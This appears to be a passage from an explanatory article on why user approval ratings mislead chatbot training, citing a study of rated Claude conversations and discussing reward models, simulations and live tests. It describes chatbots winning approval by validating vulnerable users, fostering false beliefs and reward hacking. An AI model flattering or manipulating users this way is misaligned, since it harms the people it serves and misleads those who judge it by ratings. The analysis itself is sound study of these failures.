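The correction fails when a / b differs between answers. Suppose a counselling chatbot's cold reply displeases 400 of 1,000 clients, but most of them leave without rating it and only 1% press thumbs down. The clinic records 12 thumbs up and 4 thumbs down, or 75% approval. A clumsy but kinder reply displeases only 300 of 1,000, but 6% of them press thumbs down. If 2% of pleased clients press thumbs up in both cases, the kinder reply gets 14 thumbs up and 18 thumbs down, or 44% approval. Training on these ratings would favour the cold reply, even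 though it displeased more clients.

The mix of raters can also change over time. In *Who's in Charge?*, Anthropic researchers Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied more than 500,000 rated interactions with Claude, the company's chatbot, from late 2024 to late 2025. Conversations that showed signs of user vulnerability became more common in the rated data. The researchers could not tell whether users had changed, become more open, or become more likely to leave ratings. As models improve, for instance, complaints about basic errors may become rarer, leaving emotional conversations as a larger share of the rated data.

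### Approval and benefit

Even if every patient left a rating, patients could approve of responses that didn't help them. Sharma and colleagues used an AI classifier to find interactions that might lead users to believe something false, leave a moral judgement to the AI or act against their own values. Severe cases were rare in ordinary traffic. Among rated interactions, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of these received a higher share of thumbs up than average.

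The results were more varied when there were signs that the harm had occurred. Conversations in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs still had above-average approval. Approval was well below average when users had acted on the chatbot's words or judgements against their own values, and many of those users expressed regret. Users who have come to believe a falsehood have no reason to give a lower rating, but users do have one if they send a message the chatbot wrote and then see a relationship suffer.

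The study is observational, so it does not show that the risky responses caused the approval. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful response. People who come for validation may also give high ratings whatever response they get. The pattern was similar across topics, which makes it less likely that a few popular topics explain the result.

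They also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. They used it to choose the best of up to 32 responses to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to invite risky answers. The chosen responses contained about as many risky answers as the original ones. The reward model therefore did not show the strong preference for such answers that the raw ratings suggested, but it did not reduce their number either.

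Patients face the same difficulty whenever the consequences arrive after the rating. In the ibuprofen example, any harm from the dangerous answer may not show for weeks. If the warning prevents that harm, the patient cannot see that it did, so even a rating given a month later may undervalue the warning.

Delaying the rating therefore solves only part of the problem. A later rating can show whether a client regrets a decision, whether a headache went away or whether a booking existed. A clinician or an objective record has to establish other outcomes, such as whether the patient avoided a drug interaction. Ratings are more trustworthy for qualities that patients can judge themselves, including whether an answer was clear, kind and relevant.

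### What simulation and live tests can each show

Researchers can simulate experiments that would be unethical with real people. Williams and colleagues could let a chatbot encourage drug use, vary the share of vulnerable users and count every harmful response, because they knew which users were vulnerable. But the results depend on how the simulated users behave, and Jackson and colleagues note that simulating a computer is much easier than simulating the person who uses it.

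Live tests use real reactions and can measure how often people respond, which Meta could not have learned from a simulation. They also reveal problems that nobody thought to simulate, such as the repeated goodbyes. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking harder because they have work to finish. This is plausible for programmers, who can see whether their code runs, but less so for a lonely person talking to a companion chatbot, who may like the behaviour that harms them.

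A live test can also make a harmful model look successful. Suppose 2% of a counselling service's clients are vulnerable, and a new model raises their approval from 50% to 90% by encouraging whatever they want to do. If nothing changes for the other clients, overall approval rises by 0.8 percentage points, and the service would probably keep the new model. Even with enough clients to measure that rise accurately, the test would lead to the wrong decision.

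A service can make its live test more informative by measuring something other than the reaction it trains on. It could randomly assign clients to the old and new models, ask a random sample a week later how they are doing, and have clinicians review some conversations without knowing which model the client talked to. The reviewers should see extra conversations with clients who seem isolated or dependent, since if 2% of conversations involve vulnerable clients, a random sample of 500 would include only about ten of them. They should also see the answers with the highest ratings, because a model that has learned to please people would show it there first.
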